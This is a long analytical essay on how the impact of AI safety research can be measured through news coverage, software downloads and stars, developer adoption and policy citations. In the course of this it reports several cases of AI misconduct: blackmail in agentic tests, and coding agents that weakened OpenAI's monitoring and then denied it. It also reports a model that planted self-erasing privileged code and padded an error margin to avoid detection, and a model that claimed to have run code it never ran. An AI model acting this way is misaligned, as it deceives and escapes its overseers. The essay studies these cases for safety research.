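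A perfect score on a famous test can be misleading. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial scenarios, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or later models in situations unlike its training. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits cannot yet rule out cases in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.

This research seems to have changed how Anthropic trains its models, but the news coverage may have had little to do with it. The company assessed Claude 4's behaviour during training, so it had a reason to act before the coverage began. Publicity may still have affected its priorities, since Anthropic calls the blackmail example "heavily discussed" and chose this problem as its case study. We would need similar accounts from Google, OpenAI and xAI to know whether the study also changed their training.

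### A monitoring failure and a training method

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring during coding tasks, and that one agent had later denied doing so. Three of four headlines used the stronger word "disabled": ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), Moon's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* (2026), and Rao's *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* (2026). The fourth, a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, was titled *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). Only its summary mentioned that OpenAI did not consider these its most severe incidents.

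The word "disabled" may not be wrong, since disabling part of a system is one way to weaken it, but it suggests that nothing was watching the agents. This matters because many people see only the headline.

Anthropic's training results from earlier that year also concern agents that act against their operators' wishes, but the main lesson is that explaining why some actions are better can work better than only demonstrating good ones, which is hard to make dramatic. The Jerusalem Post did cover the work, with a section headed "Ceased engaging in blackmail", so the earlier scare about blackmail helped a technical result get news coverage. Harcup and O'Neill found that 31% of lead stories were follow-ups of this kind.

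It isn't clear whether the OpenAI incidents or the training method deserved more attention. The incidents happened in real work and revealed a weakness in a safeguard, while the training method might prevent misbehaviour in many future models. But a count of news stories would reflect how easily each could be told as a story, regardless of its effect on risk.

### Which AI risks reach the news

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort the harms described in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the American articles, 37% covered social, economic or environmental harms, 31% covered malicious use, and 20% covered the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, the category closest to most technical safety research. An article could count in more than one category.

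Within that 20%, left-leaning outlets tended to write about unreliable systems and easily broken guardrails, while right-leaning ones focused on extinction or loss of control. The sample leaves out most paywalled journalism, since the researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they identified. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which covers 27 countries, similarly places societal risks at the top and existential risks near the bottom.

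News coverage of AI is sometimes cautious rather than sensational. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found a mostly cautious tone in 208 articles from three leading American newspapers, though coverage was more positive when developers or vendors discussed their own products. However, the articles date from mid-2021 to mid-2022, before ChatGPT and the surge in coverage that followed. Another study of three newspapers, described in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, found frequent comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons and climate change.

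These studies count stories about risks without tracing them to research papers. They suggest that a safety paper's topic strongly affects its chance of coverage, but they don't measure what share of important safety results reaches the news.

### Attention as a route to lower risk

Attention may still reduce risk even when it goes to research for the wrong reasons. Voters may demand rules, regulators may ask for tests, and companies may fix problems that embarrass them. Allaham and colleagues note that investigative journalists helped expose a child benefit scandal in the Netherlands and problems with COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts have used to predict reoffending. Journalists can also uncover harms that a company would prefer not to report.

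Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether dramatic warnings about AI distract the public from the harms it already causes. Huber reports that people stayed aware of present threats even after seeing apocalyptic warnings. This counters one objection to publicity about extreme risks, but it doesn't show that such publicity makes anyone safer.

News coverage can change what people do. Selvaraj and colleagues describe a children's emergency department that doubled its testing for "flesh-eating bacteria" during a surge of local stories about the infection, although the number of patients with symptoms that justified a test had not changed. Attention to AI could likewise increase safety activity without directing it to where the risk is.

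To show that attention lowers risk, researchers would need to show that coverage changed a decision and that the decision prevented harm. Even the first step is difficult. Suppose developers fix 30% of publicly known problems within six months without news coverage, and 45% with it. If coverage were random, researchers would need about 160 problems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

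Editors choose what to cover, and they may choose the problems that companies would have fixed first anyway. Researchers could address this by comparing fix rates for problems disclosed on quiet news days and on days dominated by another big story. But if a busy day only reduced the chance of coverage from 60% to 30%, a 15-percentage-point difference in fix rates between covered and uncovered problems would shrink to 4.5 points between the two groups of days. Detecting that difference would require about 1,800 problems in each group, and AI safety is unlikely to have that many comparable cases.

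Comparing different behaviours at the same company would be more practical. *Agentic Misalignment* also tested whether models would help with corporate espionage, which got much less attention in these headlines than blackmail. If developers reduced blackmail much faster than espionage, publicity would be a plausible reason, especially if internal records showed that priorities changed after the stories appeared. Researchers would then have to check the models on unfamiliar tests, because a company could fix the publicised behaviour without fixing the underlying problem.

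Attention could also increase risk by discouraging disclosure. The first wave of blackmail stories named Claude because Anthropic had run the test and published the result, although other companies' models later behaved similarly. Disclosing too little can also draw criticism, and Nolan's May article mentions that Google and OpenAI had faced it for delayed or missing model cards. But if embarrassing headlines hurt a company more than a late report does, it has a reason to test or publish less, and outsiders would then learn about fewer problems while there is still time to fix them.

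## Downloads, repository stars and tool use

Some safety research produces software that other people run, such as programs for testing AI models. These users may never cite the software or appear in a news story, but the websites that host it count bookmarks and downloads. These counts seem closer to use than citations or headlines. However, a download or bookmark can happen without anyone learning anything from the software.

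| Count | What adds one to it | What can inflate it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repository stars | A user of GitHub, the main site for sharing code, clicks "Star" on a project's page | Purchased, traded or rewarded stars |
| Package downloads | A server sends out a file that installs the software | Automated builds, mirrors and repeated installs |
| Dependent projects | Another project lists the software among the things it needs | Abandoned projects and spin-offs by the same developers |
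| Model downloads | A program requests a particular file belonging to an AI model | Automated tests and repeated loading |

### Package downloads and dependent projects

Most AI safety tools are Python packages, which people usually install from the Python Package Index (PyPI). Someone who installs a package on a laptop typically adds one download per version, because the installer keeps a copy of the file. Automated builds, which reassemble and test a program whenever someone changes it, often start without saved copies and download every package again. A team that runs 20 builds a day on each of four versions of Python could add 2,400 downloads a month to every package it uses.

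Mirrors, which are copies of the whole index on other servers, may hide some downloads of popular packages and inflate the counts of obscure ones, according to PyPI Stats, a site run by the Python Software Foundation. Estève reports in *PyPI in the face* that total downloads of a new package called skore rose by about two thirds between March and June 2025, from 2,214 to 3,670, but downloads through the two standard installers quadrupled. In March, a mirroring program and other scripts had accounted for about half the total.

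Automated downloads may inflate the counts of popular packages. The machine learning package scikit-learn gets about 100 million downloads a month, while its website gets 1.2 million visitors. Its most downloaded release in 2025 dated from December 2021. More than half of one day's downloads came from computers running Amazon's version of Linux, which led Estève to guess that automated jobs in Amazon's cloud explain much of the traffic. Only 10–15% of downloads carried the label that marks automated builds, so if he is right, filtering by that label would miss most of the automated traffic. PyPI doesn't display download counts, and the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls them highly inaccurate.

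Counting dependent projects avoids some of this, since each project counts once however often people install it. Dependents also explain why star and download counts can differ so much. The small utility typing-inspect had 364 stars, 53.9 million downloads in a month and 7,082 dependent repositories, according to ecosyste.ms' *typing-inspect*. Most of those downloads presumably came from people installing something else. The image-processing package imgaug has about 14,700 stars and 171,000 monthly downloads in PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to inspect-ai*. That is about 12 monthly downloads per star, compared with roughly 148,000 for typing-inspect.

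### Fake stars

Stars are easy to buy. Sellers offer them in batches of 50 or 100, and some startups buy them because investors treat stars as a sign that a product is viable. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched records of 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns. One is an account that stars a single repository, does at most one other thing there that day, and does nothing else on GitHub. The other is a group of at least 50 accounts that star the same ten or more repositories, with at least half the group starring each repository within a 30-day period.

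A search for these patterns found 6.0 million suspected fake stars. Fake accounts also star popular repositories to look normal, so He and colleagues looked for repositories that had probably sought the stars. They kept those where suspected fakes exceeded 50 in some month and made up most of that month's stars, and where suspected fakes were more than a tenth of all the repository's stars. This left 18,617 repositories with 3.81 million suspected fake stars, about 1% of all stars in the period.

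The method caught 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign. By January 2025, 90% of the repositories it had flagged no longer existed on GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. This is good evidence that most of the flagged repositories were fraudulent, but some were probably false positives. For example, if a training course asked 60 newcomers to open accounts and star its software, and they never used GitHub again, their stars would look much like bought ones.

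Most of the deleted repositories seem to have been malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Among those that survived, AI projects were the largest group apart from spam, and many were startup products or code for academic papers. Scaling up the study's sample gives roughly 270 surviving AI repositories over more than five years, which is not many. A well-known safety tool therefore probably has few purchased stars, but a sudden jump in an unfamiliar tool's stars is somewhat suspicious.

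Fake stars attracted real ones for less than two months and then became a liability. In the Music Lab experiment, by contrast, false popularity became real for most songs. Programmers may be harder to fool because they can try the software, or projects that buy stars may be worse than average.

Even real stars don't show that software works, because people can star a project without running it. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* found that only 39% of the safety benchmark repositories it studied ran without modification.

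### How unequal model downloads are

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, measures a model's downloads by counting requests for a small file that normally comes with the model. Its *Models Download Stats* explains that this includes requests for information about the file, even if nobody fetches it. A program that only checks whether the file has changed can therefore add a download. Publishers can pay extra for detailed logs that let them count separate users.

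Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, had better data. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day, from June 2020 to August 2025. The 2,875 models selected for being among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week made up 0.15% of the 1.88 million models on the site but accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. If citations within a field and year have the spread that Traag reports, the most cited 0.15% of papers get about 3% of the citations. The comparison is a little unfair because the download data mix models of all ages and types.

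Some of this inequality comes from automation. For example, automated tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, download an old model called OPT-125M whether or not anyone wants to use it. To reduce this problem, Longpre and colleagues sometimes count only downloads within a year of a model's creation. No single model then has more than 2.9% of the total. This rule also excludes real use of older models, and researchers who study models' internals often work with old, small ones.

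Anyone counting downloads also has to choose whom to credit when someone downloads a modified version of a model. Longpre and colleagues consider it valid to credit either the people who modified it or the developer of the original. The same choice arises for safety tools, because many of them build on each other.

### Three safety tools

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect, a toolkit for building and running tests of AI models, in May 2024. TransformerLens lets researchers record and alter a language model's internal calculations while it runs. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one model to hold simulated conversations with the model under test and another to score the transcripts for behaviour such as deception.

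TransformerLens has the most stars, with 2,593 about three years after its creation, according to SourcePulse's *TransformerLens by TransformerLensOrg*. Inspect had 2,170 in June 2026. Petri had 943 after only about six months, according to SourcePulse's *petri by safety-research*. But Petri gained the most stars per month, averaging about 160, compared with 90 for Inspect and 70 for TransformerLens, although launch publicity may account for much of Petri's figure.

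Inspect and TransformerLens differ much more in downloads. DepScope's *transformer_lens* shows 19,775 downloads a week in April 2026, or about 85,000 a month. Pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* shows 3.7 million downloads of Inspect in 30 days around September 2026, about 43 times as many. Large organisations run tests on many machines at once, while one researcher can spend weeks with a single copy of TransformerLens, so the download ratio doesn't show how many more users Inspect has.

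Petri and Inspect have the most documented use. Anthropic reports using Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI used a pre-release version to build tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later made Petri a major part of how it checks whether models tend to sabotage AI research. Both a developer and a government therefore use Petri's results to judge particular models. Anthropic's account doesn't mention any release that changed because of these results.

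TransformerLens is further removed from such decisions, because someone first has to discover something with it and then turn the discovery into a test or safeguard. One project that depends on it, *glassbox-mech-interp*, aims to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. PyPI Stats lists 820 downloads of that project in a month, more than half in a single week, so its effect is probably still small.

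Use by an important organisation doesn't show that a tool gives the right answers. Models often notice that Petri is testing them and may behave better as a result. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes changes that produced a median 47% drop in how often Claude models said in their reasoning that they were in a test, so more than half of the problem remained. The changes also made opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, and some models missed them. A lower score for taking drastic action on their own initiative could therefore partly reflect missed opportunities rather than better behaviour.

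### Inspect, from stars to documented use

| Indicator | Figures for Inspect | Impression it gives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stars | 1,281 in August 2025 and 2,170 in June 2026 | A growing project for specialists |
| Downloads | 115.5 million in total by about September 2026 | Software with a huge audience |
| Dependent projects | At least seven related packages by its creator, and some by others | A small group of connected tools |
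| Documented use | AISI, Apollo Research, METR and other governments | A standard tool among a few important evaluators |

The download figures are the least stable. The shares that pepy.tech gives for each version imply about 24 million downloads in the latest quarter. If 3.7 million came in the last 30 days, the previous two months averaged about 10 million each. A few organisations changing how their machines install software could easily cause a drop of almost two thirds, whereas the number of people testing AI models is unlikely to have fallen that much. The most downloaded version was dozens of releases out of date, which suggests that automated systems were reinstalling the same version.

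The projects that depend on Inspect give a better idea of how it fits into the field, but they overlap. The PyPI profile of Inspect's creator, *JJ Allaire*, lists related packages for purposes such as analysing transcripts and running Petri audits. The Decoder noted when Petri launched that it uses Inspect. Installing *petri-braintrust*, a PyPI add-on that sends Petri's results to a commercial monitoring service, also downloads Petri and Inspect, so one person's decision to install it can add to three download counts.

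Documented cases of use are much more informative than download or star counts. In its announcement of a guide to building evaluations, AISI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial and now uses it to build all its new evaluations. A staff member at METR, which measures how well AI agents can work on their own, calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations. AISI chose these examples to promote its own tool, so they don't show how many organisations tried Inspect and rejected it.

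They do give some idea of Inspect's counterfactual impact. Apollo Research already had working software and would presumably have kept running tests without Inspect. It said Inspect had features that "would take us months to build", so the main benefit was probably getting better tests sooner. Without Inspect, a new government institute with no software of its own might not be ready to test a model before its release.

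### Who uses a tool, and for what

A developer can use the same tools to make models more capable. Inspect's companion collection has more than 200 evaluations, including tests of coding, reasoning and behaviour. A safety team might run a coding test to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks, while a product team might run it to check whether the latest training improved the model's coding. Both uses add to the same download count. TransformerLens can likewise help someone find a dangerous behaviour or a more efficient design.

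This doesn't make Inspect a capabilities project, since evaluators have to measure a model's abilities to judge what it might do. Capabilities teams also have their own testing software, so Inspect may not help them much. But a funder can't tell from its downloads how much of the benefit goes to safety.

The counts also leave out how much power each user has. Suppose a developer runs a safety test before releasing a model. The test has a 5% chance of revealing a serious flaw the developer would otherwise have missed, and the developer then has a 50% chance of fixing it, so the test has a 2.5% chance of leading to a fix. Suppose also that each outside user has a one in 1,000 chance of finding such a flaw, and that a user who finds one has a one in 200 chance of persuading the developer to fix it. It would take about 5,000 outside users to produce the same expected number of fixes. These numbers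 are invented, but outsiders who can't change a model or delay its release clearly need some way to influence the people who can.

Outside users also improve the tools. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect, and some of their work probably makes AISI's own tests more reliable. A widely used tool is easier for a developer to adopt, because new employees may already know it and other evaluators can check the results. A large user base can therefore help a tool reach the people who control releases, even if most users never influence a release.

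A funder comparing tools could ask each developer which organisations run its tool before a release and what those organisations did after the last bad result. Developers might keep the answers confidential or give flattering ones, but the funder would learn more from three specific cases than from another million downloads.

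## Adoption by AI developers

Adoption means that an AI developer uses a research result in building, testing or releasing a system, and it comes in degrees. Developers sometimes name the research behind their tests in system cards, and they sometimes give their reasons for a release in launch announcements.

| Level | What the developer does with the method | Where an outsider might see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
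| Cited | Lists the work among its references | Research papers and technical reports |
| Tried | Runs it on a model at least once | Research papers with authors at the company |
| Used in testing | Runs it while checking a model before or at release | System cards and evaluators' reports |
| Used in the released system | Builds it into the model's training or safeguards | System cards, technical reports and launch announcements |
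| Decisive | Releases or designs a model differently because of it | Stated reasons for a decision |

Some safeguards have probably reached the top level. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Two months later, it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that safeguards pass queries on some topics to a less capable model, on average in under 5% of sessions.

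Even decisive adoption doesn't always reduce risk. Fable 5 is surely safer with safeguards than without them, but if Anthropic would otherwise have kept the model private, adopting the safeguards gave many more people access to a more powerful system.

### What outsiders can see

A system card is the most detailed source, but the developer writes it and chooses which methods to describe. Evaluators' reports are more independent, though not completely. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and tested how much the model could speed up AI research, but did not try to assess its alignment. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied on similar access and on information from Anthropic. In both cases METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

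These reports can reveal uses that a list of safety papers would miss. METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, and its main evidence included the model's performance on a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The contest is capabilities work, but METR now uses a version of it to judge risk.

How developers decide to release a model is much harder to observe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its main argument about misaligned models on eight claims. Interpretability is one of many kinds of test in the company's alignment assessment, which supports one of four parts of the third claim. Anthropic also redacted the public version. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of a later system card, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the company gathers a lot of data on its main risk categories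 "and then we vibe". If decisions do rest on an overall impression, even the people who make them may not know which test was decisive.

Confidentiality also hides methods that developers tried and abandoned, and methods used at companies that publish less than Anthropic. Published documents therefore understate how many methods developers use, and they may overstate how much the methods described mattered, since companies have reasons to show off their safety work.

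### From activation oracles to tests of Claude

A language model internally represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, December 2025) showed that a model could learn to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. The researchers built on a 2024 method by Pan and colleagues, but used about a million training examples of several kinds, including yes-or-no questions and predictions of nearby text.

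They tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, a model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. In another test, the secret was a hidden instruction, and the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles matched or beat every other method on three of four tasks.

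Karvonen worked at Truthful AI, a research organisation, and MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Four of the 11 authors worked at Anthropic, and the experiments included Claude Haiku 3.5, whose internals are not public. Anthropic's staff had therefore tried the method before anyone could cite it.

About seven weeks after the paper came out in December, Anthropic listed "activation oracles" among the tools it had used to assess Claude Opus 4.6. Its next system card, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, explains that the company had trained its tool differently from the paper's method, so the listing does not show that Anthropic had quickly adopted that method. Anthropic had since renamed the tool an "activation verbalizer" to avoid confusion with the method of Karvonen and colleagues.

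Anthropic published the details on 7 May. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a pair of models that they train together. The first, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation $h$. The second, the reconstructor, sees only that description and produces a guess, $\hat{h}$, at the original numbers. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate guesses, and the team measures success by

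$$1 - \frac{E\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{E\|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0 and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The models in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8. An activation oracle, by contrast, needs training questions whose answers researchers already know, which limits what it can practise on.

The four Anthropic researchers who co-wrote the December paper also co-wrote the May one, three as lead authors and one as last author. The two methods share a general idea and, for a while, shared a name. *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game*, a forum essay, describes verbalizers as based on the December paper and takes this as a sign that developers might apply outside research to their most advanced models within weeks of its publication. The documents support a weaker conclusion, that Anthropic helped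 to develop activation oracles and tried them but used its own tool on Mythos Preview.

Citations could hardly have reflected any of this. The cut-off for highly cited work in the dataset of 521 contributions is 45.8 citations a year. A paper gaining citations at that rate would have about six after seven weeks and 14 by 7 April, and the actual counts would be lower because citing papers take time to write. The verbalizer had no paper of its own until May, and Anthropic had used it on two models by then.

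### What the verbalizer revealed and what followed

Early versions of Mythos Preview covered up their actions in at least two cases. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it planted code that would run with extra privileges and then disable itself. The model's comment in the code gave an innocent reason for this, but the verbalizer described it as "cleanup to avoid detection". In the other, the model accidentally saw the answer to its task, submitted it, and widened the stated margin of error to look less suspicious. Anthropic did not observe this behaviour in the final version.

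Some of this appeared in the model's written reasoning, although the forum essay claims that none of it did. The model called its first plan "sneaky", and in the second case it wrote that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Another interpretability tool also detected signs of deception in both cases. Anthropic might well have found the cover-ups without the verbalizer.

The verbalizer contributed more when the model wrote nothing suspicious. In simulated safety tests, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs that it recognised a test, and in most of these the model did not say so. The same signs appeared in roughly 0.3% of about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions at Anthropic.

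These percentages are uncertain because a second method of detecting test awareness agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, which also sometimes produces false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found its statements about broad themes more reliable than its specific claims, and claims repeated across nearby words more likely to be true. But they could check only claims about the text the model had read, not claims about what the model believed.

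The December method has a related problem. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle can do well by reconstructing the surrounding text from an activation and answering from that. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the oracle found more than a person could learn by reading the text.

None of the verbalizer's findings seems to have determined how Anthropic released Mythos Preview, since the company attributes that decision to the model's cyber capabilities. The clearest practical result came from Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the user's supposed native language. Researchers then traced the problem to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. This kind of discovery lets a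 developer fix the data. But a chatbot that answers in the wrong language is mostly a nuisance, and its developer would want to fix it for commercial reasons anyway.

### Continued use, and a method that may have lost its place

Anthropic kept using the verbalizer and automated more of the work. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes an AI investigator that reads transcripts with the verbalizer's help and looks for differences between what the model wrote and what it represented internally. In one transcript, the model claimed that a new strategy for a computer game had won "in my runs", although it had no way to run code. According to the verbalizer's output, the model "never actually ran it in the session".

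The company concluded that none of the patterns it found this way indicated a significant misalignment concern. It raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but attributed this to recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The method was still at "used in testing" on the adoption scale.

The November system card for Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), describes a similar investigator with interpretability tools. The investigator found evidence linking the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of test transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. This is a serious gap, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test is far more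 worrying than one that becomes slightly more cautious when it does.

The verbalizer may have displaced an older, well-cited method, the sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features that each ideally correspond to one concept, such as bypassing security. In April, Anthropic used these features to monitor Mythos Preview's training on a large scale, and it sometimes fixed problems the monitoring revealed. In the September section on the model's internals, Anthropic described only the verbalizer.

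Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a developer might switch away from sparse autoencoders because someone has to work out what each feature means and the features can miss things unpredictably. Still, leaving a method out of one section doesn't prove that Anthropic stopped using it, and the May paper used sparse autoencoders to check the verbalizer's results.

If Anthropic did switch away from sparse autoencoders, citation counts would be slow to reflect it. The oracle and verbalizer papers both compare their methods with sparse autoencoders, so papers on possible replacements still add to the older method's citations. Sparse autoencoders also have the better documented effect on how Anthropic trained a model, so the verbalizer isn't more valuable just because it is newer and more prominent in system cards.

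### What developers would have done anyway

Adoption is a better sign of practical value than a citation, but developers adopt research for many reasons. They may choose methods that make products more useful, as they did with human feedback training, or that prevent embarrassing failures. A method with commercial value can still improve safety, but companies are more likely to have developed it without help from safety researchers.

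The verbalizer is an example of how difficult counterfactual impact is to estimate. Pan and colleagues had already trained models to answer questions about activations, and several people at Anthropic were working on the problem. Chalnev independently developed a method with a verbalizer and a reconstructor. Anthropic would probably have had a similar tool before long even without the December paper.

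Suppose the paper brought the tool forward by two months. Anthropic published its assessments of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview about two months apart, so the paper's impact on testing would be roughly what the tool added to one assessment. This is much less than the value of every use of the tool since then, though it could still be worth a lot if that assessment caught something dangerous.

Adoption by a company with no connection to the original research would be stronger evidence that publication mattered. Anthropic released code and trained verbalizers for several open models, so other developers can use the method without having to develop it themselves. If their system cards start to describe what they found with it, that will be much stronger evidence that the May paper changed how companies test models.

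### When only careful companies adopt

Adoption could make careful companies safer but still increase overall risk if, as critics of technical safety research argue, it slows those companies and lets careless ones pull ahead. Testing takes time and computing power, and a bad result may force a company to retrain its model. Companies that skip this work could attract more investment and use their better models to speed up their own research, which would extend their lead.

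Whether this outweighs the benefit depends on how much a measure helps and how much it slows down the companies that adopt it. Suppose only the leading company's system could cause a catastrophe, and the chance of one is 1% if a careful company leads and 3% if a careless one does. If the careful company has a 60% chance of leading, the overall risk is $0.6 \times 1\% + 0.4 \times 3\% = 1.8\%$.

A measure that lowers the careful company's risk from 1% to $r$ per cent reduces the overall risk only if that company's chance of leading stays above $1.2/(3 - r)$. The table gives this threshold for several measures.

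| Reduction in the careful company's risk | Its chance of leading must stay above |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 57% |
| 25% | 53% |
| 50% | 48% |
| 90% | 41% |

The argument is therefore strongest against measures that take a lot of time and help only a little. A test that lowers the careful company's chance of leading from 60% to 55% isn't worth running if it cuts risk by a tenth, but it easily is if it cuts risk by half.

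Many safety measures slow companies down very little, and some speed them up. Training an activation oracle for a model with 70 billion parameters took the equivalent of 90 hours on a single advanced chip. The verbalizer presumably takes more computing, since it involves training two models together, but a company can run it alongside other tests. The safeguards on Fable 5 probably helped Anthropic compete, because they let it sell a model it might otherwise have kept from the public.

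This reply is weaker when a test is easy to run but the problem it finds is hard to fix. If a careful company finds deception that it can't quickly train away, it has to choose between a long delay and a risky release, while a company that never ran the test carries on. Research that makes problems easier to fix avoids much of this difficulty, as do rules that apply to every company.

Companies seem to differ in how much they engage with outside safety research. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, found programmes to mentor or fund outside safety researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but none at DeepSeek, Meta, xAI or Zhipu AI. The comparison measures support for research rather than adoption of its results. DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI let anyone, including outside researchers, download their leading models,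 which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI did not.

An informal comparison by a forum commenter supports the same conclusion. The commenter searched Semantic Scholar for companies' recent interpretability papers and compared their citation counts with safety ratings from AI Lab Watch, a website that scores AI companies. For almost any definition of interpretability, the commenter expected Anthropic and Google DeepMind to rank ahead of OpenAI, and all other companies to rank far behind. If companies pursued interpretability only for profit, those with the highest safety ratings would have less reason to do the most of it.

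That is weak evidence, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. With five companies, two unrelated rankings would have a rank correlation of at least 0.9 about 4% of the time, so anything short of almost perfect agreement could easily be chance. The search also undercounted research from Anthropic, which publishes much of it on its own website. And if the ratings reward publishing safety research, the two rankings will agree to some extent because both partly measure publication. Comparing what several companies did after the same test gave a bad result would be more informative, but few of them publish enough for outsiders to do this.

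## Uptake in policy and law

Policy uptake is the use of research in official documents, rules, standards or laws. Laws can bind careless AI companies as well as careful ones, so research that shapes a law could reduce risk where voluntary adoption fails. Some policy uptake leaves public traces, which databases now count.

### How databases find research in policy documents

Overton, which began in 2019, is the largest of these databases. Many policy documents have no reference list, so its software looks for references throughout the text. Overton's *How are scholarly references matched in policy documents?* explains that the software splits a document into paragraphs and scores each one for signs of a reference, such as authors' names or "et al." If the score is high enough, the software extracts details such as the title and year, searches Crossref for them, and accepts a result that is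 similar enough to the paragraph. Overton aims to find at least 80% of references to scholarly work, with at least 98% of its matches correct.

Overton can't match a paper that Crossref doesn't list, unless it has indexed the paper separately as a policy document. This rules out most forum posts and company web articles. It probably rules out many preprints too, because arXiv registers its papers with a different agency. A government report could therefore cite an AI safety preprint without Overton counting the citation.

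Policy citations also don't always come from governments. Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, examined 17.5 million documents in Overton and found scholarly references in 7.7% of them. The share was 4.7% for government documents, 20.9% for intergovernmental organisations and 31.0% for think tanks. These figures imply that governments wrote only about half of the documents that cite research. Documents on legal topics were the least likely to cite research.

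### Which papers policy documents cite

Few papers have any policy citations. Murat and colleagues mention two earlier estimates from Altmetric's data, 0.32% of papers from 2000 to 2014 and 1.12% of papers from 2012 to 2018. The figure is about 4% in Overton, which covers more documents.

*Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (Asatani, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) covers only intergovernmental organisations, such as the World Health Organization. These organisations had directly cited 0.71% of papers published since 2015, but some chain of citations connected 93.3% of papers to their documents. Counting only direct citations misses research that reaches officials through someone else's paper, while counting indirect ones includes almost every paper.

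Policy documents disproportionately cite papers that researchers also cite heavily. Among papers published from 2005 to 2014 and cited in American government documents, 14.1% are in the most cited 1% for their field and year. If about 1% of all papers have policy citations, then 14% of that top 1% have at least one, compared with 0.9% of other papers. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for citations and impact, this overlap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between scholarly and policy citations. Scholarly citations therefore predict policy citations fairly well, although most of the top 1% would still have none.

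Officials may cite these papers because they are good or because famous papers are easier to find. Asatani and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of who wrote a paper. In climate modelling, they identified 258 scientists who accounted for 30% of the papers with policy citations. They matched 2,450 of these scientists' papers with papers by others on nearly identical topics. Policy documents cited 50.1% of the influential scientists' papers and 28.1% of the matched papers.

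Asatani and colleagues suggest that close relationships with policymakers may explain the gap, and 38% of the influential scientists had written for the UN's climate science panel. But the comparison seems partly circular, since scientists counted as influential if policy documents cited many of their papers. Topic apparently mattered much more than authorship, because even the other scientists' papers were about 40 times as likely as the average paper to be cited in a policy document.

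Two studies examine what AI policy documents cite. Cabral and Salles-Filho (2024), in *Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development*, found that the cited research comes mostly from high-impact journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Much AI safety research appears as preprints or conference papers, so officials may be overlooking it, or Overton, which supplied the data, may be failing to match citations to it. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *How does scientific research influence policymaking?*, studied nearly 10,000 AI policy documents and found that research often reaches governments indirectly, through intergovernmental organisations. A safety paper could therefore influence a national policy that does not cite it.

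### What a policy citation can mean

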